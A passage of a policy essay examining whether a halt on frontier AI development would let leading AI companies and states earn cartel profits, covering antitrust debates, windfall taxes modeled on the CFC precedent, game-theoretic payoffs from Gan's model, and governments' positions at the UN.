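The waiver has little support in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law, because they could collude and stifle competition. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, well beyond Amodei's waiver for conversations. The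 Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. From the left, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse.

Some senators had been more sympathetic, and earlier in 2026 they secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in a version of the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

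The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for most safety work. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law offers several routes, with differing degrees of protection and oversight. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts about an exemption for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed one but wanted guidance from the agencies, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

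Another expert in the Chamber's survey doubted that courts may weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court refused to consider whether this was true, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and exceptions are left to Congress. A judge in the AI case might therefore never consider whether the danger is real.

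This reasoning doesn't apply to a government-ordered halt, since companies don't break antitrust law by obeying other laws. Under such a halt, the companies could lawfully earn a cartel's profit, and more reliably, because the state would punish any company that cheated.

### The argument over regulatory capture

A month before the September essay, Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture. On the podcast *All-In*, the investor Gavin Baker said that Anthropic wanted a future in which it and the American government decided who could use very powerful AI. He also said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". David Sacks, who co-hosts the podcast, repeated his claim that Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, and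 that such rules would eliminate start-ups and open-weight models. He later added that a licensing agency would make companies wait in a queue for approval of their models and put the United States at a disadvantage to China.

Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. He pointed to SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI that Anthropic supported, which he said exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. Anthropic also favoured stricter government tests for frontier models than for weaker ones. Its preferred form of pacing would restrain only the very best models, and he said this "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers". He thinks AI concentrates power because it needs so much compute, and that fair rules can spread power out, much as courts protect weak people better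 than mobs do.

Sacks's argument applies to rules with a high fixed cost. If every developer had to pay $10 million for approval, the expense would ruin a start-up but barely affect a company with billions in revenue. The argument doesn't apply to rules that exempt start-ups, so Amodei's case is stronger for the proposals he lists. Kahn also agrees with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, though he concedes that chains probably find the rules easier to follow.

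Amodei's reply does not address how pacing would affect competition among the leaders. If the same limit bound Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, it would protect each from the rivals most likely to take its customers. A start-up two years behind would be free to advance but would threaten none of them for some time. Slower progress could also save money. If the company in the example halved its development spending to 40, it would turn a loss of 20 into a profit of 20, even as followers narrowed the gap. Leader-only pacing can therefore help challengers while raising the leaders' profits, at least until the challengers become competitive.

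The companies' present proposals would save them much less. Waiting 14 or even 90 days before using a new model for research would delay the leaders somewhat, but it would leave chips, staff and most development spending in place. I think Amodei is mostly right about the financial effects of the pacing he has proposed, but he would be wrong about a deeper slowdown that applied only to the top few companies.

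Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's worry is genuine but argues that all his proposals happen to benefit Anthropic. When he proposed to slow the race, the company was winning it, had just had two profitable quarters, and already did the kind of testing and auditing it would have the government require of everyone. Karpf also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent, because they would either earn salaries from its backers or end up applying for jobs there. He wants government to set and enforce the rules. That would help against weak oversight, but if government imposed a halt without taxing the resulting profits or admitting newcomers, the leaders would still collect rents.

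### Taxing the windfall

The United States has dealt with rents of this kind before. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were chemicals in refrigerators and aerosols that damaged the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 obliged countries to cut production. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency gave the five American manufacturers production quotas based on what each had made in 1986. Because the quotas limited supply and kept out new producers, the price would rise while the cost of making CFCs stayed the same. The agency estimated that the manufacturers might gain $1.8 billion to $7.2 billion by the end of the century.

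Congress responded with a tax, which took effect in January 1990, six months after the quotas. It started at $1.37 a pound for the most common CFCs, more than they had cost before the limits, and reached $5.35 by 1995. Customers turned to substitutes and recycling, and American production soon fell well below the quotas. This suggests the tax was holding output down more than the quotas were. If so, the right to produce was worth little, and the Treasury collected most of the windfall.

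For AI, a government could tax the use of models above the cap. In the example, if no newcomers entered during a halt, a tax of 50 on the company's sales would cut its profit from 50 to 0, the same as if followers had reached the cap. The company could not easily pass the tax on, because some customers would switch to open-weight models if it raised its price. The tax would also remove one reason to prolong a halt, because the company would no longer earn extra profit from its old models while rivals were kept from building better ones.

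AI would be harder to tax than CFCs, though. CFCs are easy to measure by weight, but a company can hide the use of an expensive model inside a bundle of software or advertising. A tax on profits would be simpler, but it would encourage companies to understate their profits, and past losses that developers carry forward would shelter much of their income from the tax for years.

A tax that took all the profit would also leave investors with no return on the billions they spent before the halt, and the companies would fight any halt that came with it. Some of their profit during a halt is a fair return on that spending. A tax that started low and rose over time, like the CFC tax, would still take most of the rent from a long halt while letting companies recover part of what they had spent. Congress should include the tax in the law that imposes the halt, because profits from the halt will give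 the companies more money to spend on opposing the tax.

A tax would not help customers, who would still pay 100 for a service that would cost 50 if followers could match the leaders. A common cap at the leaders' level would be better for them, and a tax is most useful where safety requires a lower cap. The revenue would go to the government that levied the tax. Most of the leading companies are American, so an American tax would take the rent from the companies but keep it in the United States.

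## Whether halting states would earn a cartel's profit

A government that taxed the companies' extra profits would collect money for as long as the halt lasted. It would also save what its country spends on racing a rival. The accusation of profiting like a cartel therefore applies to states as well as companies.

### A cartel or a public good

A state cartel is a group of governments that restrict what they sell so that foreign buyers pay more. The best-known example is OPEC, which five oil exporters founded in 1960. In the crisis of 1973–74 its members roughly quadrupled the price of oil, and importing countries, many of them poor, had to pay it. An American trade union later sued OPEC for fixing prices, but the courts declined to judge how foreign governments managed their own oil. Antitrust law would probably be just as ineffective against a cartel of AI states.

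Governments also sometimes pay for a benefit they cannot keep from others, which economists call a public good. The campaign that eradicated smallpox between 1967 and 1980 cost about $300 million. Countries that had contributed nothing were also freed of the disease, and everyone could stop vaccinating.

A halt could act as a cartel or protect every country, depending on the danger it averts. If a race would probably end in catastrophe, stopping it protects even countries with no AI industry. If the danger is imaginary, the states with AI industries save money while their customers abroad go without better systems. One agreement can also have both effects. The Montreal Protocol's quotas threatened to enrich the manufacturers of CFCs, and they also protected the ozone layer for countries that had never made CFCs.

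Developers under a halt could still sell as much use of their existing models as their chips allowed, whereas OPEC's members pump less oil. Customers would therefore be unlikely to face a sudden price rise like the 1973 jump in oil prices.

### The payoffs in Gan's game

Gan's paper includes a game between a leading state and a following one, each of which either halts or races. A state's gain from a mutual halt, compared with a mutual race, is

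(p₂ − p₀)(Y + χZ) + c − d

Here p₂ is the chance of catastrophe if both race and p₀ is the chance if both halt. Y is the value of survival, Z is the added value of strategic control, and χ is the state's share of that control. Racing costs c and halting costs d. The term with the probabilities is the value of reducing the danger, while c − d is what the state would save even if there were no danger.

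Gan sets p₂ at 0.4, p₀ at 0.1, Y at 1, Z at 4, c at 0.8 and d at 0.2. He gives each state half of the control, so each gains 1.5. A state that is ahead would probably win more than half. If the leader's share were 0.7 and the follower's 0.3, the leader would gain 0.3 × 3.8 + 0.6, or 1.74, and the follower 0.3 × 2.2 + 0.6, or 1.26.

Gan's game has no third player, but a non-developing state is easy to add. Such a state has no share of control and no development costs to save, so only Y applies to it, and it gains 0.3. The table repeats the calculation for lower estimates of the danger. It does not yet subtract the value of the better AI systems that non-developing states would miss.

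| Chance of catastrophe with a race and with a halt | Leader | Follower | Non-developing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 10% (Gan's values) | 1.74 | 1.26 | 0.30 |
| 10% and 1% | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| The same in both cases | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

With Gan's values, most of the leader's gain comes from averted danger, so the halt is mainly a public good. But if a race carries a 10% risk, savings from not racing account for about two-thirds of the leader's gain and three-quarters of the follower's. If the halt averts no danger, it would in effect be a cartel, because the two developers still gain 0.6 each while the non-developing state gains nothing and loses access to better models.

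No evidence establishes these values. Gan acknowledges this for Y and Z, and calls the others illustrative. In his more detailed simulation, which starts from the AI Futures Project's pessimistic estimate of the danger, the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a race and 2.3% with a 36-month halt. Those figures would raise the non-developing state's gain to 0.78.

The game also assumes lock-in, because Gan gives each state the same share of control under a halt as in a race. That fits a halt that freezes each state where it is. Under a common cap, the follower would catch up, and the shares might become equal. With equal shares and Gan's estimates of the danger, the leader's gain from a halt would fall from 1.74 to 1.02 and the follower's would rise from 1.26 to 1.98. With equal shares and a 10% chance of catastrophe with or without a halt, the leader would lose 0.12 and the follower would gain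 1.32. A leading state that saw no danger would therefore have little reason to accept a common cap.

### Why a pure cartel would be hard to hold together

Each state would also have to pay for monitoring, since its rival might race in secret. With equal shares, racing while the other side halts is worth 3.2 to a state, against 2.5 for a mutual halt. To deter secret racing at the start of a halt, inspectors need about a one-in-three chance of discovering a secret programme within 12 months. That monitoring costs each state 0.86 in Gan's example, which is less than its gain of 1.5.

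If the halt averts no danger, a state's gain from it falls to 0.6, and cheating becomes more attractive because racing alone adds no risk. With a 10% chance of catastrophe whether or not states race, inspectors would need a two-in-three chance of catching a cheat. Monitoring would cost each state about 2.5, four times its gain from the halt. The cartel could hold only if monitoring cost about a quarter of what Gan assumes.

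Gan's monitoring cost is as uncertain as his other values, but the direction of the result is plausible. Fear of catastrophe helps keep both sides from cheating, and two states that halted only to save money would lack that fear. Gan leaves out the profits they could also make from foreign customers, but those profits would have to be large to cover the difference.

### What the leading states would forgo

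The leading states would lose economic growth, and estimates of how much vary widely. Chatham House cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise productivity by about 0.5% over ten years. For the United States, whose output is around $30 trillion, that is about $150 billion a year by the end of that period. A halt would cost less than this, because existing models would supply part of the gain. Industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion worldwide, so a halt might even save money if Acemoglu's forecast is right.

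But Acemoglu published his forecast in 2024, before AI had begun to do much AI research. If better models added one percentage point to annual growth for ten years, American output would be about 10% higher at the end of the decade, worth roughly $3 trillion a year. The savings from a halt would be small by comparison.

A halt would also limit military uses of AI. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that states increasingly associate AI with survival, influence and military advantage, so they will not restrain it on trust. It cites Ukraine, where cheap drones and AI-assisted targeting changed the fighting faster than any treaty could regulate it. A cap on very large training runs would not affect most such weapons, since a targeting system needs far less compute than a frontier model. A halt would mainly stop the development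 of stronger general systems for planning, intelligence and hacking. If both sides halted, neither would face the other's stronger systems, so each would lose less security than if it halted alone.

Leading states would also give up the chance of a decisive lead. Chatham House describes the prize in the race as a strategic advantage that rivals could not match. According to Stanciuc, President Trump told reporters in September that whoever wins with AI wins. In Gan's example, control is worth four times as much as survival without it, and some leaders may see it in much the same way. But when a state has a chance of a decisive lead, its rival has a similar chance. A mutual halt removes both chances, and is worth most to the state that is less confident of winning.

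### What non-developing states would forgo

These states would lose the cheaper and better systems that continued development would bring. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% over the next decade under the right conditions, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). A country that lost this entire gain to a halt would have an income of 100 instead of 104. It would break even if the halt cut the chance of a catastrophe that destroyed everything by just under four percentage points. A country that believed the 10% estimate of extinction risk cited by Scher and colleagues would accept the loss if the halt removed even half of that risk.

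The loss would probably be smaller, because much of the gain should come from wider use of existing systems. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, argues that the opportunity within these countries' reach is to adopt AI by improving governance and business conditions. They could still make both improvements during a halt. If a country lost only a quarter of the 4%, a one-point cut in the danger would be enough.

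The World Bank is far more optimistic than the IMF. It has said that AI could bring developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they closed their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. If such gains required models that a halt would forbid, a poor country could reasonably accept considerable danger to achieve them. But a country without reliable electricity has to fix that first, with or without a halt.

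Some of these states would also lose the chance to become developers themselves. At the United Nations in September 2026, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to shape its AI with "the development of its own models", according to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). A cap below the leaders' existing models would limit that right.

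### What they say they want

CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* records that in September 2025 Council members were worried about digital inequality and disagreed over whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to each country. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations raised AI at the 2026 General Assembly, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

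Pakistan came closest to making the cartel charge. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that Pakistan took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports his argument that if a few countries set the pace and restricted others, existing divides would grow and a safety agenda could become a strategy of exclusion. He also said that everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so a handful of companies or capitals should not decide how to manage them. Dar thus accepted that a halt might be a public good but objected to the way a cartel would run it.

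Other governments asked mainly for access to AI or a say in its rules. Bangladesh's prime minister wanted technology transfer, training and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of Congo supported a proposed fund to help countries build their own AI capacity, and its foreign minister objected to developing countries being "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted every state to have a chance to shape the rules. In July, delegates to a conference in Shanghai had warned that advanced computing could become concentrated in rich economies, according to *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026).

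Nigeria and Argentina were more hostile to restrictions. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said that his country would not surrender its technological future to "paranoia", and that he hoped to see AI used in areas including health, education and farming. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed regulating AI in advance.

Some wealthier states without a frontier developer asked for more control. Finland and Norway launched a call for testing before deployment, independent evaluation, common standards and perhaps an international institution. Norway said 22 leaders supported it at the launch. The call does not ask for a halt, but Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* shows that some people outside government want one.

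Oil importers did not ask OPEC to pump less, but some of AI's customers want tighter limits on its development, which suggests that these customers expect to benefit. The other customers' wishes are compatible with a halt that gave them access and a vote.

### If it is a cartel, why does the leader refuse to join?

The American government has repeatedly rejected a halt. Trump called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg (2026), *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" (Borenstein and Peltz (2026), *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Trump also refused to cooperate with China on AI, saying that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). He chose self-regulation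 instead, and on 29 September he and a group of AI executives signed a voluntary accord that includes internal and external reviews (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*).

Members of a cartel normally want it to exist, so this conduct is evidence against the cartel charge. The usual reply is that a state can profit from a mutual halt and still prefer to race while the other halts, as both states do in Gan's example with equal shares.

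This reply explains why a state would cheat on a halt better than it explains why a state would refuse one. After OPEC introduced quotas in 1982, many members pumped more than they had agreed to, but they still signed the agreements because they wanted the others to hold back. Similarly, a government that simply wanted to race alone would do best to sign a halt and then break it, because refusing would lead to a race with its rival, which is worth only 1.0 in Gan's example. The reply also depends on the leader's share. With a share of 0.7, the leader would get 3.22 from a mutual halt and 3.20 from racing alone, so it would have no reason to cheat.

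A better explanation is that the American government thinks it would do better in an open race than under a halt. Suppose it saw no danger and expected a halt to keep its share of control at 0.7. With Gan's other values, it would prefer to race if it thought racing would raise that share above 0.85. Trump's dismissal of the danger and his confidence in the American lead fit this explanation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium.

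The danger would not have to be very high to change such a government's mind. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that a reckless state might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. With Gan's values, a leader certain to win complete control would race at those odds, because racing would be worth 3.95 and a perfectly safe halt 3.6. Above a 12% chance of catastrophe, it would prefer the halt. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the true danger is far higher, so they expect any government that understood it to want a treaty.

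Distrust may also explain some of the refusal. The United States might doubt that China would keep an agreement, and Chatham House writes that China cannot accept verification that opens its companies' confidential weights and training to outsiders. This makes it hard to know how much China's friendlier tone means. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says that China does not oppose international oversight within a United Nations framework. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Security Council against "digital hegemony" and called AI a shared asset for humanity. As a follower, China would gain more than the leader from a common cap, so we would expect it to take these positions even if it saw no danger.

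China also does not seem to regard an American slowdown as an offer to share the profits. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-owned *Global Times*, reports that Chinese experts think Americans on both sides of the debate want to contain China.

The refusal is therefore good evidence that the present American government is not trying to form a cartel. It is much weaker evidence that the United States would not profit from a halt, because a state can turn down a profit when it expects to win something larger. A later government that was less sure of winning might want the halt for the savings.

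### Terms that would change the balance

The simplest improvement for non-developing states would be guaranteed access to the leaders' models. The United States already offers access of a kind. *US rejects global AI governance* (IANS, 2026) reports that Kratsios told the Security Council that the country wanted allies and partners to share in the benefits, and that the State Department's Jacob Helberg urged countries to seek "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships instead of building every layer of the technology themselves. But when Helberg spoke, on 25 June, Washington's order barring foreigners from Anthropic's two best models was still in force. Access that one government can withdraw overnight is of little use to a country planning its hospitals around it.

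A treaty could allow suspension only for a proven violation and by a vote that includes states without AI developers. It should also forbid the United States and China to agree on prices or divide up customers. The two now compete for partners, the United States through its Pax Silica group and China through a new AI cooperation organisation that Pakistan helped to found. That rivalry would protect customers during a halt unless the two countries agreed to end it.

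Benefit-sharing has a mixed history. In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with other countries, and *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an article in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, asks whether poorer countries will similarly get to own AI or only rent it. Ownership carries a risk, however. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor, using heavy water from the United States. This is another reason to give other countries guaranteed access to the strongest models instead of copies of the weights.

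The Montreal Protocol is a better precedent. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members created a fund to help them pay for the switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had held out for such help. Under an AI halt, the states that had been developing frontier AI could put the money they saved into a similar fund for data centres, electricity and training in poorer countries. Their remaining gain would then come from averted danger, like everyone else's, which would largely answer the charge that they were acting as a cartel.

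Halting states might just be able to afford to pay everything they save by not racing into a fund. In Gan's example with equal shares, each state saves 0.6 and has 0.64 left after paying for monitoring at the start of a halt. Each state would have to pay into the fund when it joined, because payments that a cheating state could stop making would increase the temptation to cheat. As chips accumulate and monitoring becomes more expensive, the amount left falls to 0.30 after a year and 0.04 after 18 months. Such a fund would therefore work only for a short halt, or for one with cheaper monitoring.

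Shared safety research would cost less and help the halt last. In Gan's simulation, an agreement under which the follower does as much safety research as the leader cuts the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month halt by about a third. Applied to the game, the same cut would keep the agreement worthwhile to both states at a review as late as 25.5 months, up from 18.9, and raise the non-developing state's gain from 0.30 to 0.33. Shared research would also spread knowledge that makes AI safer without spreading the models.

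The leader has a reason to share with the follower too. If the leader would win 55% of the control instead of half, the follower gains less from the halt and is more tempted to break it, and the last review at which the agreement holds moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60% it moves to month 2.9, so on these numbers a halt that locked in a very unequal position would hardly last three months. The leader could make the halt last longer by giving the follower better terms, such as a common cap or more chips, though each concession would reduce its own gain.

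Fixed review dates would limit the damage if the halt turned out to be unnecessary. Developers would keep saving money after the danger had passed, whereas non-developing states would benefit only if the halt averted danger, and would go without better systems while it lasted. Their votes would therefore be a useful check on a halt that had become a cartel. They would need to keep a vote on whether to continue the halt at every review, unlike the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, who in 1995 gave up their power to let it lapse.

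A treaty could require separate majorities of the powers developing frontier AI and of other states to renew the halt. Leading states might try to buy votes with aid or access, as critics accused Japan of doing in the International Whaling Commission, so the access guarantee would have to protect states that voted against the leaders. A serious drawback would remain, because the leading state could end the halt at any review by voting no, even if the danger was as great as ever.
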